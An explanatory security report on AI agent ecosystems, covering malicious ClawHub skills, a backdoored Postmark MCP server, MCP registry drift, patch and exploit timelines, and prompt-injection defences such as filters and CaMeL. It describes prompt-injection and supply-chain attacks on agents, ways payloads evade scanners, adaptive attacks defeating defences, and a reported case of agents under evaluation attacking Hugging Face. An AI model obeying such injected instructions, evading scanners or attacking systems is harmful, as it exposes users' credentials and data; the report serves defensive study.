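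Loading a malicious skill gives the attacker influence over the agent, because the skill's instructions enter the model's context with the same authority as the owner's. An update can later change the code or text of an add-on the user already trusts. If the add-on is a remote server, its operator can change it without the user installing anything.

Add-ons can become dangerous in four ways, which call for different defences:

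- A malicious add-on has an author who intended harm from the start. Review before publication has a chance of catching it.
- A careless add-on has an honest author and an ordinary flaw, such as a missing login. It needs a patch.
- In a takeover, an outsider gains control of an honest developer's add-on. The credential exposed at Smithery, the MCP hosting company, would have allowed this on a large scale. Maheshwar explains that an attacker could have run commands inside the hosted servers and read the API keys that clients sent to them.
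- In a later change of behaviour, the add-on's own author makes a harmless version harmful. Review at publication can't catch this unless the registry repeats it for every version.

### The fake Yahoo Finance skill

The skill "yahoofinance" on ClawHub contained no finance functions. Its instruction file described a separate program, "openclawcli", as necessary for those functions. When a user asked for a share price, the agent would pass on the installation steps as if they were part of normal setup.

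Windows users were told to download a password-protected archive from GitHub and run the program inside. Mac users were told to visit glot.io, a code-sharing site, and paste a command into their terminal. That command first displayed a legitimate-looking web address, then decoded scrambled text into a second command, which fetched a script from the attacker's server and ran it.

The user ran the malware outside OpenClaw, so the command policy did not apply and none of the allowlist patches would have helped. If the agent had tried to run the Mac command itself, the policy might have stopped it. The skill's folder held only text and links, so there was little for a malware scanner to detect.

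### The campaign on ClawHub

The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the start of February and judged 341 malicious. It attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. By 16 February the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious skills had risen to 824. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share of the registry had fallen from 11.9 to about 7.7 per cent.

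The ClawHavoc skills used the same false prerequisite as the finance skill. The finance skill probably belonged to this campaign, because its Mac command contacted the same internet address. On Macs, the payload was Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser data and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Of the skills, 111 posed as cryptocurrency tools, and another 29 had names, such as "clawhubb", that someone might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's own software.

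The six skills outside the campaign used other methods. Two were working search tools for a betting market, but a line hidden about 180 lines into their code gave the attacker control of the machine. Another posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's credentials file to an outside address.

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) recovered 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, including ones the registry had already deleted. They came from 50 accounts, but two of those accounts had published 569 of them. The number of malicious skills therefore reflects how easily an attacker could publish in bulk, and is a poor guide to how many attackers there were.

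Koi does not say how many victims there were. VPN Central mentions thousands of downloads, but downloading a ClawHavoc skill was not enough to infect anyone. The user or the agent also had to install the fake prerequisite.

### The mail server that changed

The fake Postmark server is an example of an add-on that became malicious through an update. Its developer copied the code of Postmark's MCP server and published it as "postmark-mcp" on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. According to Koi, which discovered the theft, the first fifteen versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that put the developer's address in the blind-copy field of every email.

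Koi describes a tool that had become part of developers' daily work, but the dates don't fit that description well. iTnews' *First malicious MCP server for AI found* reports that the first version appeared on 15 September 2025 and the malicious code two days later. An author can produce fifteen versions in a weekend, so that many versions don't show that a tool has a long record.

The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 total downloads of the package, counting the harmless versions and the harmful one together. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day. According to Security Boulevard's *Malicious MCP Server Found Quietly Stealing Emails* (2025), that estimate assumes 1,500 downloads a week, a fifth of them in use, and about 300 organisations, with 10 to 50 emails a day from each. Nobody had counted the organisations or the emails. Postmark's owner, ActiveCampaign, confirmed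 that the package was malicious, but none of these accounts identifies a victim.

The developer deleted the package after Koi made contact. Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* points out that copies already installed would keep forwarding mail until users removed them.

### How many skills are malicious

Published estimates run from under 0.2 per cent to more than a quarter, largely because the studies count different things.

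*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one of the strictest definitions of a malicious skill. The skill must do something harmful, such as stealing credentials or running hidden functions, and its code must suggest that this was deliberate. In January 2026 the researchers collected 98,380 skills from two catalogues that gather them from public GitHub projects. They used text patterns and a language model to pick out 4,287 suspicious skills, then ran them in isolated containers with fake credentials as bait. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, and two reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16 per cent of all the skills collected. One actor was responsible for more than half of the 157.

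That figure is a minimum, because each test run lasted at most 60 seconds and a malicious skill can delay its attack for longer. When the researchers read 413 of the candidates they had not confirmed, they found that 1.9 per cent were attacks they had missed. Another 93 per cent contained code that had not activated during the test. If a tenth of those dormant skills were malicious, the total would more than triple.

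Guo and colleagues applied different standards to the two main parts of their collection. Two researchers read the code and text of each skill collected from ClawHub and judged whether it was malicious, without requiring the attack to work in a test. The team also generated skills and kept the 3,214 that passed a sandbox test. A skill passed if it showed at least one of its intended harmful behaviours. An attempt to manipulate the agent with text also passed if the agent recognised the attack and refused. The collection can't show how common malicious skills are, because the team found the existing skills by following up earlier reports.

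Other studies define malicious skills more narrowly or more broadly. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) puts 82 of its 131 confirmed malicious skills in a separate group because they hid a payload behind a harmless cover story. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) argues for measuring intent and capability separately. A skill that can read every file may be a legitimate backup tool, but a legitimate skill with too much authority is still dangerous if an attacker can influence it.

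| Count | Skills examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, start of February 2026 | 2,857 on ClawHub | Skills judged malicious in an audit | 341 (11.9%) |
| Snyk, cited by Guo and colleagues | 3,984 on ClawHub | Confirmed malicious payload | 76 (1.9%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 in two catalogues of GitHub projects | Harmful behaviour in a test, with signs of intent | 157 (0.16%) |
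| Earlier study, cited by Liu and colleagues | Skills from public marketplaces | Any risky pattern, whatever the intent | 26.1% |

Koi and the security company Snyk examined the same registry, but their rates differ by a factor of six. Snyk probably scanned ClawHub slightly later, since the registry was larger by then, and removals between the two scans may explain part of the gap. The much lower rate that Liu and colleagues found reflects their catalogues as well as their definition. An attacker could upload hundreds of skills directly to ClawHub, whereas the two catalogues also included a large amount of GitHub code written without malicious intent.

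Some skills are hard to classify under any of these definitions. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a ClawHub skill called money-radar that advised users on banks and brokers. The skill installed no malware and gave users the advice it promised. But Unit 42 found that it also downloaded a list of about 60 products from its author's website and instructed the agent to always use the referral links, which earned the author money.

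### Silent drift in the MCP registry

Researchers noticed the one change to the fake Postmark server. To find out how often registry entries change in general, Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers in MCP's public registry that had multiple versions, looking at each server's description, software packages and endpoint (the network address clients connect to).

Of these servers, 51.1 per cent had changed at least one of the three. Silent drift, in which an entry keeps its identifiers while its description or destination changes, occurred in 40.6 per cent. The endpoints of 370 servers, or 4.2 per cent, had moved to a different host. MCP does not warn clients of such a move, and a client that follows it sends its requests, and perhaps the user's credentials, to a machine the user never approved.

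Most of this drift is probably innocent. Rewritten descriptions were by far the most common kind, found in 3,242 of the roughly 3,600 servers with silent drift. Half of all the servers that changed did so on the day they were first published, which looks like developers tidying up a new listing. Companies also move servers to new hosts for ordinary reasons, such as a cheaper provider. Kraishan doesn't claim that any of the 370 moves was malicious, but a takeover would look the same in the registry.

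Servers with silent drift had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity scanner finding. Odds are the ratio of servers with a finding to servers without one, so this is not quite the same as being three times as likely. For example, if 5 per cent of stable servers had such a finding, about 13.5 per cent of drifting servers would.

This association doesn't show that drift causes flaws or that drifting servers are hostile. Kraishan suggests that careless development leads to both drift and flaws, but a project's size or age could also explain the link. The comparison doesn't adjust for either, and larger and older projects had more findings. Hosting could matter too, since a server that runs on the internet has an endpoint that can move and network code of the kind the scanner flagged most often. The findings are also raw scanner results, many of them false alarms. Drift may still help decide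 which servers to examine first, since anyone can see it without reading code.

The registry can't show changes to tool definitions (the names and descriptions that the model reads), which are the changes that matter most to an agent. Its entries have no field for these definitions, and none of its 72,606 version records contains any. A client gets the definitions from the server when it connects, so the operator of a remote server could poison a tool's description without changing the registry entry. Kraishan's method would also have missed the Postmark theft, which changed one line inside a package but left the package's name, description and purpose the same.

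### What registries have added

ClawHub first responded to the February campaign by letting users report skills, according to Secure Blink. It then added automatic screening by VirusTotal, a Google service that scans files with many antivirus programs, and by ClawScan, a code checker. On 1 June 2026 it announced that NVIDIA would also help screen skills.

Unit 42 examined the registry between February and May, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were the main checks, and found five harmful skills still available. One, published in May as a trading assistant, used nearly the same false prerequisite as ClawHavoc, yet ClawHub's automatic check passed it. Another had its payload at the top of a text file, followed by 22 megabytes of padding to exploit the fact that many scanners skip very large files. JFrog had exposed this skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May. ClawHub deleted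 all five after Unit 42 reported them.

Five failures show that the screening had gaps, but calculating its success rate would require knowing how many malicious skills people submitted and how many ClawHub blocked. The falling share in Koi's two counts doesn't establish that rate either, because the registry nearly quadrupled in those two weeks. Palo Alto Networks sells Koi's scanning product, so the two companies share a commercial interest in their warnings.

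Guo and colleagues offer a better test of the scanners. VirusTotal was among the best of the 12 configurations they tried on malicious skills collected from ClawHub, but near the bottom on the full benchmark, which covers many more kinds of attack. The share of malicious skills it caught differed by up to 66 percentage points depending on which set the researchers used. VirusTotal does well against known malware repeated hundreds of times, as in ClawHavoc, but has much less to recognise in a skill that attacks only through a paragraph of English. The strongest specialised scanner had a similar weakness. It caught 98.4 per cent of attacks placed in code but did far worse on those written as instructions to the agent.

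False alarms limit how strict a scanner can be. A scanner that wrongly flags 1 per cent of legitimate skills would flag about 980 of them in the collection of 98,380 skills that Liu and colleagues studied, which included 157 confirmed malicious ones. Someone then has to check the flagged skills, and that work grows as submissions increase. Guo and colleagues cite a rise in daily submissions on major platforms from under 50 to over 500 within weeks.

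Kraishan recommends that the MCP registry record tool definitions with each version, publish the differences in a form that clients can read, and require fresh consent when an endpoint moves to a new host. Until then, clients could pin an add-on by saving the package's hash and the host's address when the user first approves them, then warning the user if either changes. Kraishan doesn't test these proposals.

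Pinning would have protected people who installed one of the fifteen harmless Postmark versions, provided they didn't approve the update. It would not have protected anyone who first installed the malicious version, 1.0.16. A signature would have helped even less, because the developer published that version under the same account as the others. Neither measure works against Money-radar, because its author edited only the list on the website and left the skill's files unchanged.

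Pinning holds back security fixes along with attacks. Half of the servers with several versions had changed their entries, and users who see a warning every few days will soon approve them all unless the client can distinguish a corrected spelling mistake from a change in where their data is sent.

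## From report to patch, and from report to attack

After a flaw is discovered, waiting for the user to approve an update is only one of the delays before the user is protected. Four intervals matter: the time from report to fix, from fix to advisory, from advisory to installation, and from advisory to first attack. There is good evidence on the first two, but much less on the last two for agent platforms.

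### From report to fix

Maintainers of MCP servers had fixed 41 of the 53 flaws that Shi and colleagues studied, taking an average of 37.3 days. The other 12 had been public for an average of 92.3 days when data collection ended. Maintainers had responded to nine of these without fixing them and had not responded to the other three.

The true waits were probably longer, because this study counts only from when a flaw first becomes public. Anthropic took about six months to fix its Git server after a private report, and this method would miss most of that time. However, a few very slow projects could have raised the averages, and the study gives no medians.

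Part of the delay comes from the work each fix takes. The average fix changed about 204 lines of code in three files. Most fixes replaced an unsafe method or cleaned up the input, and three removed the feature.

Many MCP servers also have nobody whose job is to handle reports. Padilla produced 68 advisories in about ten weeks and found that most of the affected authors were individual developers. Some patched within 24 hours, and others didn't reply for weeks. A few had abandoned their code while copies of it were still running on the internet. Kumar and colleagues noticed that some MCP projects had no SECURITY.md, the file in which a GitHub project explains how to report a flaw.

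Vendors have not become noticeably faster at fixing software in general, according to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI systems in vulnerability research. The review sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings on to vendors. The median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the most recent quarter was 148 days, but the data for that quarter covered only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws.

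The initiative gives vendors 120 days, and that deadline may determine when they release patches. A vendor that could write patches twice as fast might still release them shortly before day 120, leaving the median almost unchanged. Google Chrome's median did fall, from 50 days in 2020–2023 to between 36 and 45 days in 2026. Google took 16 to 26 days to fix Chrome vulnerabilities when the report credited an AI system. All these figures count from the report to the vendor, which is normally private, so they are not directly comparable with the 37 days for MCP servers.

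Medians for fixed flaws also leave out the flaws that nobody fixes, and there the way a report arrives seems to matter a great deal. Lbath and colleagues compared several disclosure programmes:

- Google's Big Sleep project sent selected reports to outside maintainers, who fixed 94 per cent of them.
- Patch the Planet, the AI-assisted programme run by Trail of Bits, reported in bulk, and maintainers had fixed 24 per cent by November 2026.
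- Anthropic also reported in bulk. Maintainers had fixed 25 per cent of the reports that an outside firm had reviewed first, and 5 per cent of those that Anthropic sent directly.

The programmes differ in the age, severity and accuracy of their reports, so the method of delivery can't explain the whole gap. Bulk reports also had low fix rates before AI was used to find vulnerabilities. Between 2019 and 2023, 26 per cent of the reports from an automated tester for the Linux kernel were fixed within 90 days. A lone developer of an MCP server who receives a batch of findings is in much the same position as these overloaded maintainers, but with less help.

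### From fix to advisory

A fix in open-source code is public as soon as the maintainer releases it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions to work out what was wrong, while most users have no reason to update quickly until an advisory appears. A long gap between the fix and the advisory therefore favours attackers.

In the Node.js study, Afonso and colleagues found that that gap has almost closed. In 2021, advisories came a median of 64 days after the patch. Since 2023, the yearly median has been between one and five days. The share of advisories with no recorded patch also fell, from 44 per cent in 2021 to 6 per cent in 2026.

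Better coordination between researchers and maintainers would produce both changes, but so would a change in who publishes advisories. Segal and colleagues found that 44 per cent of reviewed advisories published between July 2022 and August 2025 were linked to an advisory on the project's own GitHub page. For a more recent group, mostly from 2026, the share was about 80 per cent. Maintainers who write their own advisories will usually wait until they have a patch, and flaws that they ignore may never get an advisory. The fall to 6 per cent is good news about the flaws that reach the database, but it doesn't show that maintainers now fix 94 per cent of all the flaws reported to them.

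### Patches that do not work

The 94 failed patches that Afonso and colleagues found were among 947 patched versions, 41 of which would not install or were no longer available. Without those 41, the failure rate is 94 in 906, or 10.4 per cent. Some of the 94 may have counted as failures only because the advisory named the wrong version.

Shi and colleagues found almost the same rate in MCP servers, where 4 of the 41 fixes (9.8 per cent) left the flaw exploitable. An older study of 4,080 security fixes, cited by Lbath and colleagues, found that about 7 per cent did not fully remove the vulnerability. The three studies used different tests and one is very small, so there is no sign yet that agent developers write worse patches than anyone else. All three rates could be too low. In the Node.js study, for example, a patch passed if it stopped one specific exploit, and a variation might still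 get through.

### From advisory to installation

Many developers learn about flaws in their dependencies from Dependabot, GitHub's alert service. Dependabot relies on advisories that GitHub's staff have reviewed, and in 2026 the reviewers fell behind, probably because of that year's rise in advisories, described earlier. Segal and colleagues measured the median time from a project publishing its own advisory to the reviewed version appearing. It rose from 0.4 days in January to 5.7 in May and 41.4 in September. A developer who waits for the alert could therefore start updating about six weeks late, even though the maintainer has already published the patch and the warning.

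People are slow to install patches even after they know about a vulnerability. According to research cited by Lbath and colleagues, a patch for software on employees' machines can take more than six months to reach 90 per cent of them. Automatic updates help, but only modestly. In a study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines, silent updates took 27 days to patch half, and manual updates took 41. Verizon reported that organisations had fully dealt with only 26 per cent of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025.

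For agent platforms, the only data on how quickly owners update are snapshots. In late March 2026, 15,000 OpenClaw installations were open to known attacks, so many owners had not updated, but that count doesn't show how long a typical owner takes. When the flaw is in a software kit, users of an MCP server built on it have to wait for two updates, first to the kit and then to the server.

### From advisory to attack

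When attackers exploit a flaw, they often do so within days of its publication. Lbath and colleagues studied CVEs that CISA added to its catalogue of exploited flaws within 90 days of publication. The median time from publication to listing was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026 (the 2026 data cover records published up to mid-July). CISA listed between 24 and 30 per cent of each year's entries on or before the day the CVE record appeared. Neither the median nor this share shows a trend.

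These numbers describe a selected group, because the study leaves out flaws that attackers began exploiting after more than 90 days and the many that they never exploited. A listing date is also later than the first attack, because somebody has to detect the attack and report it to CISA.

The security company Mandiant instead measures the average time from a patch to the first observed attack. That average fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025, meaning that the first attack came a week before the patch on average. Most of that fall came before AI systems were finding vulnerabilities in real software. The two measures can both be right, since they start from different events and a few attacks that began long before the patch can easily lower the average.

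AI could shorten this interval further. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview used public patches to write exploits for browser engines within hours. GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information that was public on the day of each release. This speedup has not yet appeared in the attack data. In 2026, public exploit code appeared a median of five days after the CVE record, compared with one or two days in 2020–2025.

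None of these statistics separates agent platforms from other software. If agent platforms follow the same pattern, attackers will start attacking a flaw that interests them within days, while a large share of users will take weeks or months to install the fix. Faster patching by maintainers does little for those users unless updates install automatically.

### The dispute over how MCP starts servers

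Some flaws never go through this sequence because the people who could fix them don't agree that they need fixing. In April 2026, for example, OX Security and Anthropic disagreed over stdio, the method MCP uses to start local servers.

An application that uses a local MCP server stores the server's command and arguments in a configuration entry. The application gives this entry to an MCP software kit, which starts the command as a new process and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output (hence "stdio"). The security firm Cantina found that the official Python kit passes the configured command straight to the function that creates the process. The TypeScript kit follows the same model. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the kit reports an error, but only after the command has run.

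This gives an attacker nothing if only the machine's owner can edit the entry, since they could run the same command anyway. It becomes remote code execution when an outsider can edit the entry. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes several applications where outsiders could do so.

Langflow, a tool for building agents, let anyone who could reach its settings page add a local server without logging in. OX found more than 915 copies of Langflow on the public internet. Letta, which hosts agents, offered only remote servers in its interface, but its own servers still accepted a local configuration if a logged-in user altered the request. OX used this to run commands on Letta's production machines. Windsurf, a code editor, let its AI agent edit the configuration file, so hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent add a malicious entry, which ran immediately.

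OX Security called this an architectural decision that every developer inherits, because the official kits in Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust all work the same way. It put the exposure at more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. Those figures measure how widely people use the kits. An installation is vulnerable in OX's sense only if untrusted input can reach the start command, and how many installations allow this is unknown. Abderrahmane Smimite, who audited his own MCP server after reading the advisory, thought the headline overstated the technical finding. OX has since added detection of this pattern to its products, so it has a commercial interest in the issue.

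Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected. In a statement that OX passed on to the press, it said an attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that LangChain, whose widely used agent library builds on the kits, gave the same answer. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio. The Model Context Protocol project's own policy does not treat attacks between a local client and server as vulnerabilities, on the grounds that both may run with the same privileges.

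Anthropic's argument works when a person adds a server to a desktop application that shows them the change. It doesn't work for Langflow or Letta, where someone who doesn't own the machine supplies the command it runs, and the owner is never asked. It also fails for Windsurf if, as OX says, the editor changed the file without first showing the user the change.

One of the two changes OX proposed to the kits was to let developers define a list of permitted commands for users to choose from. Developers of existing applications would need to write such a list, and users could no longer start a server that the developer hadn't foreseen. A list of program names is also weak protection. Flowise, another tool for building agents, already allowed only certain commands and removed special characters, but OX got past the filter in a single step because one permitted program had an option for running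 any other command, much as researchers got past OpenClaw's command allowlist.

The other proposal was a setting that developers would have to switch on, with about one line of code per application, before the kit would run arbitrary commands. It would warn developers who had never thought about the danger, but it wouldn't stop an attack on an application with the setting on. OX's own example applies the setting to an ordinary server, and if every ordinary server needs it, developers will soon copy it without thinking.

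The security vendor MCPProxy (2026) defends Anthropic's position as technically correct and points out that replacing stdio would break hundreds of existing servers. That is a strong argument against removing stdio, but both of OX's suggestions would keep it.

Anthropic's approach leaves the work to each application. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires applications that install local servers with one click to show the complete command with all its arguments, display a warning and get the user's consent before running anything. The code editors Visual Studio Code and Cursor have such dialogs. The blog den.dev welcomed them in July 2025, but warned that malicious authors can make a command hard to read and that users too readily run commands labeled as MCP servers. A dialog on a user's screen also doesn't protect a web application that starts servers on its own machines.

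The applications do have their own flaw, since they passed strangers' input to a function meant to run commands. But a safer default in the kits would have helped developers who never read a security policy, and the opt-in setting took so little work that it was worth adding even if it prevented only some of the mistakes.

Without a central change, OX had to report the problem project by project, and it says it made more than 30 disclosures. Its table of affected products has ten entries, nine rated critical and one high. The table gives Bisheng and Jaaz the same CVE number, presumably by mistake. LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT had patches when OX published the table. Of the other seven, OX marked six, including Windsurf and GPT Researcher, only as reported, and one as having a warning. Some of the seven may have released fixes since. Langflow's maintainers received OX's report on 11 January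 2026 and first acknowledged it directly on 18 March, 66 days later.

### What attackers have done

News reports often use "exploited" for three different things. A **scan** is a request that checks whether a machine runs a certain program, and researchers send many of these. An **attempt** is a request that carries an exploit, whether or not it works. It may hit a patched machine, or a decoy that a security company set up to record attacks. A **confirmed compromise** requires evidence from the victim's side, such as logs, stolen data or malware on the machine.

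The commands OX's researchers ran on six live platforms don't fit neatly into any of these categories. They prove that an attacker could have got in, and they are stronger evidence than a laboratory test because they ran on real companies' systems, but the researchers who ran them wanted the flaws fixed.

Criminals have also attacked agent-building tools. CISA added a Langflow flaw, CVE-2025-3248, to its catalogue in May 2025, about four weeks after the CVE record appeared. This flaw was separate from the one OX reported and much simpler, because Langflow ran Python code that anyone sent to a certain address. In Flowise, the feature that connects to MCP servers ran a user's server settings as program code. That flaw, CVE-2025-59528, had the maximum severity score of 10, and VulnCheck reported attacks on it in April 2026, more than six months after disclosure.

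Both cases are evidence that attackers used the exploit and did not only scan for targets. They don't establish how many organisations lost control of a machine, because catalogue entries and sensor records don't identify victims. Both flaws were also ordinary ones in programs exposed to the internet, so an attacker could reach them without manipulating a model.

Lbath and colleagues cite several incidents in which attackers used AI agents, along with the July 2026 case in which agents under evaluation at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face. In these cases the agent was the attacker's tool or the attacker itself, so these incidents don't show how often agent platforms are attacked.

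### Why confirmed attacks are few

Researchers have reported thousands of flaws in agent software, but only a handful of attacks using them are publicly known. Attackers may have had little interest so far, or they may be attacking without anyone noticing.

Attackers plausibly have little interest in these flaws because many are poor targets. An OpenClaw flaw may give an attacker access to just one person's laptop, and only if the attacker can send that person's agent a message. Many public MCP servers disappear within days. In early 2026, criminals who wanted to reach agent users had an easier route through malicious skills on ClawHub.

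Prompt injection attacks could just as plausibly be going unnoticed, because even an expert has trouble spotting them in the logs, and a home user with an agent has no security team to read them. CISA's catalogue is also incomplete, because it lists only flaws that have a CVE. In March 2026, 170 of OpenClaw's advisories had no CVE, so the catalogue could not have included those flaws however often attackers used them.

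Lbath and colleagues describe a similar puzzle in software generally. Reported flaws more than doubled in 2026, but attacks did not speed up. Defenders may have kept pace with the extra flaws, or attackers may not yet be using AI at scale or in ways that the catalogues capture. They conclude that they can't yet tell from the records which explanation is right.

For agent platforms, the reason so few attacks have been confirmed probably depends on the kind of flaw. Security companies watch the public internet closely and detected attacks on Langflow and Flowise, so they would be unlikely to miss a large campaign against exposed servers for long. For those servers, low interest among attackers is the better explanation. Injection and attacks on local machines leave far less for outsiders to see, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that they are rare.

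Researchers could test this with decoy agents that have realistic mailboxes, fake credentials and complete logs. If the decoys recorded no attacks for months, that would strengthen the case that attackers have little interest. If someone used a decoy's fake credentials elsewhere, that would reveal a theft that a real victim might never have noticed.

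## Defences against injected instructions, and the attacks that tested them

Most of the evidence about defences against prompt injection comes from tests, because few real attacks on agents come to light. Developers have tried to stop the model from following an outsider's instruction, and to limit the harm if it does. The first approach is easier to add to an existing agent, but it has done badly whenever testers were allowed to adapt their attacks.

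### Warnings, filters and training

The simplest defences change how the prompt presents outside content. Spotlighting marks or encodes that content to make its source clearer to the model. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside content, so that the request comes last. Both methods add little overhead, but they depend on the model following the marking or the repeated request.

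A filter is a separate, usually smaller model that scans outside text before the main model reads it. Developers train it on harmless text and known attacks, and the platform withholds anything it flags. The main model needs no changes, but the withheld text can include parts the user wanted. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test in which an agent behind the filter PromptGuard finished only 16 per cent of its users' tasks while under attack.

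Developers can also train the main model to rank instructions by source, an approach known as the instruction hierarchy. The developer's instructions come first and the user's second, while text returned by a tool has no authority. In training, the model is given tool results that contain conflicting instructions and learns to ignore those instructions. Because the ranking is learned and not enforced by the runtime, injected instructions with unfamiliar wording can still get through.

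A few defences use a hidden check. One of them, MELON, runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with one to summarise the tool results. If the agent repeats a tool call from the first run, MELON treats the call as caused by text in those results.

### What adaptive attackers did to them

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences of these kinds. For most of them, the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Ten of the defences dealt with prompt injection, and the other two mainly with jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.

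The attacks were adaptive, meaning the attacker could study the defence and revise the attack until it worked. A program proposed several versions of the injected text, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the best versions to write the next batch. In one variant a language model rewrote the most promising candidates, and in another the attacking model was retrained on its scores. The program also received the filter's confidence score when the defence was a filter. The researchers also ran a contest in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

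| Defence | Type | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the request | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training | Near zero | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Near zero | Above 90% |

The rows aren't a ranking, because the tests differed. Attacks on StruQ only had to make the model print a set phrase, while attacks on MetaSecAlign had to make the agent carry out a harmful task. PIGuard, another filter, did better than most but still let through 71 per cent of attacks. MELON let through 76 per cent of attacks from an attacker who knew nothing about it and 95 per cent from one who knew how it worked. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human contestants together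 succeeded in every scenario.

Filters failed partly because many successful injections read like routine office notes. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of real notes.

These rates show that a determined attacker can get past the defences. They are a much weaker guide to how long that would take, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and a criminal who sends one email usually gets no score back for the attempt.

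### Why a fixed test overstates protection

If a filter blocks 99 of 100 known attacks, a fixed test that tries each one once reports an attack success rate of 1 per cent. An attacker who discovers the one that works will keep using it and succeed nearly 100 per cent of the time. The user's safety depends on the best new attack, which an average over old attacks doesn't measure.

The problem gets worse when developers build a defence from the same collections of attacks that they later test it on. *AutoDojo* (2026) is a benchmark that rewrites its injections to suit each defence, using a fairly small budget. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, the PIGuard filter stopped all the fixed attacks, but 28 per cent of the rewritten ones succeeded. Nasr and colleagues got 71 per cent against the same filter with different tests and a stronger attacker, so neither figure is an upper limit on how often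 attacks can succeed.

In a more recent example, all 720 attempts against Claude Code failed in a test that Anthropic commissioned. The researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of a small number of targeted tries, according to *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026).

Developers responded by training their models against attackers that adapt. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained through self-play, in which attacker and defender improve against each other. OpenAI says it needed a stronger attacker because its latest models already scored near the maximum on common robustness tests. There is some precedent in image recognition, where training against attacks helped only when the attacks were optimised during training, and only against the kinds of attack used.

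Training on more attacks doesn't necessarily make a model safer, though. Help Net Security reports that researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology retrained a small model separately on the output of two attack tools, one of which had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The model trained on the larger set did worse against new attacks, with 19 of 40 tasks hijacked at worst, compared with 11 of 40 for the model trained on the smaller set. The same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups they tried. The researchers think the tool that found more attacks had mostly reworded a few tricks.

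Their own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check each action against the user's request. Fixed attacks then succeeded less than half a per cent of the time on average. Attackers that kept rewriting their attacks for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the 40 tasks, which the researchers had chosen because they were easy to attack. This is a real improvement, but it was shown on small models.

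### Limiting what a deceived model can do

The second approach assumes that some injections will succeed. It starts from Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, which splits the agent's work between two language models. A planning model receives the user's request and chooses the actions, but never reads outside text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, turns this pattern into a working system. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain its design. Suppose a user asks for a summary of Monday's meeting notes to be emailed to Julie. The planning model writes a short program, which in simplified form might be:

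```
notes = find_file("Monday meeting")
summary = reader("Summarise these notes", notes)
send_email(to=contact("Julie"), body=summary)
```

An ordinary software interpreter then runs the program line by line. In this example, someone has added a sentence to the notes telling the agent to forward the user's inbox to an outside address. The planning model never receives this sentence, because the notes are only a named value in its program. The quarantined model (`reader`) does receive it and may treat it as an instruction, but that model can only return text. The program contains one email to one recipient, and the added sentence can't make it send another email.

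A request to email the summary to whoever chaired the meeting is harder to protect, because the recipient's address has to come from the notes. An attacker can then change the address without changing the program. To prevent this, CaMeL records where each value came from and who may read it. Before sending the email, the interpreter applies a policy, such as a rule that private data may go only to people already allowed to read it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient address as an example of what this check blocks.

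The resulting guarantee is called control-flow integrity. Outside text can influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new action. The guarantee doesn't ensure that what the agent writes is true. If the poisoned notes contain a false deadline, Julie may receive an authorised email that repeats it.

The guarantee also assumes that the user's request can be trusted, that someone has written sensible policies, and that incoming data is labelled correctly. If a user pastes an attacker's text into the request, CaMeL gives that text the user's authority. Information can also leak through the program's behaviour. For example, if a program fetches a web page only when a private message mentions a redundancy, the page's owner can learn something about the message from the visit.

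CaMeL makes an agent somewhat less useful and considerably increases the computing it needs. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, report that it completed 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks, while an undefended agent completed 84 per cent. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Requests such as "deal with whatever this email asks for" are presumably the hardest for it, because the planning model would have to write the plan before the email is read.

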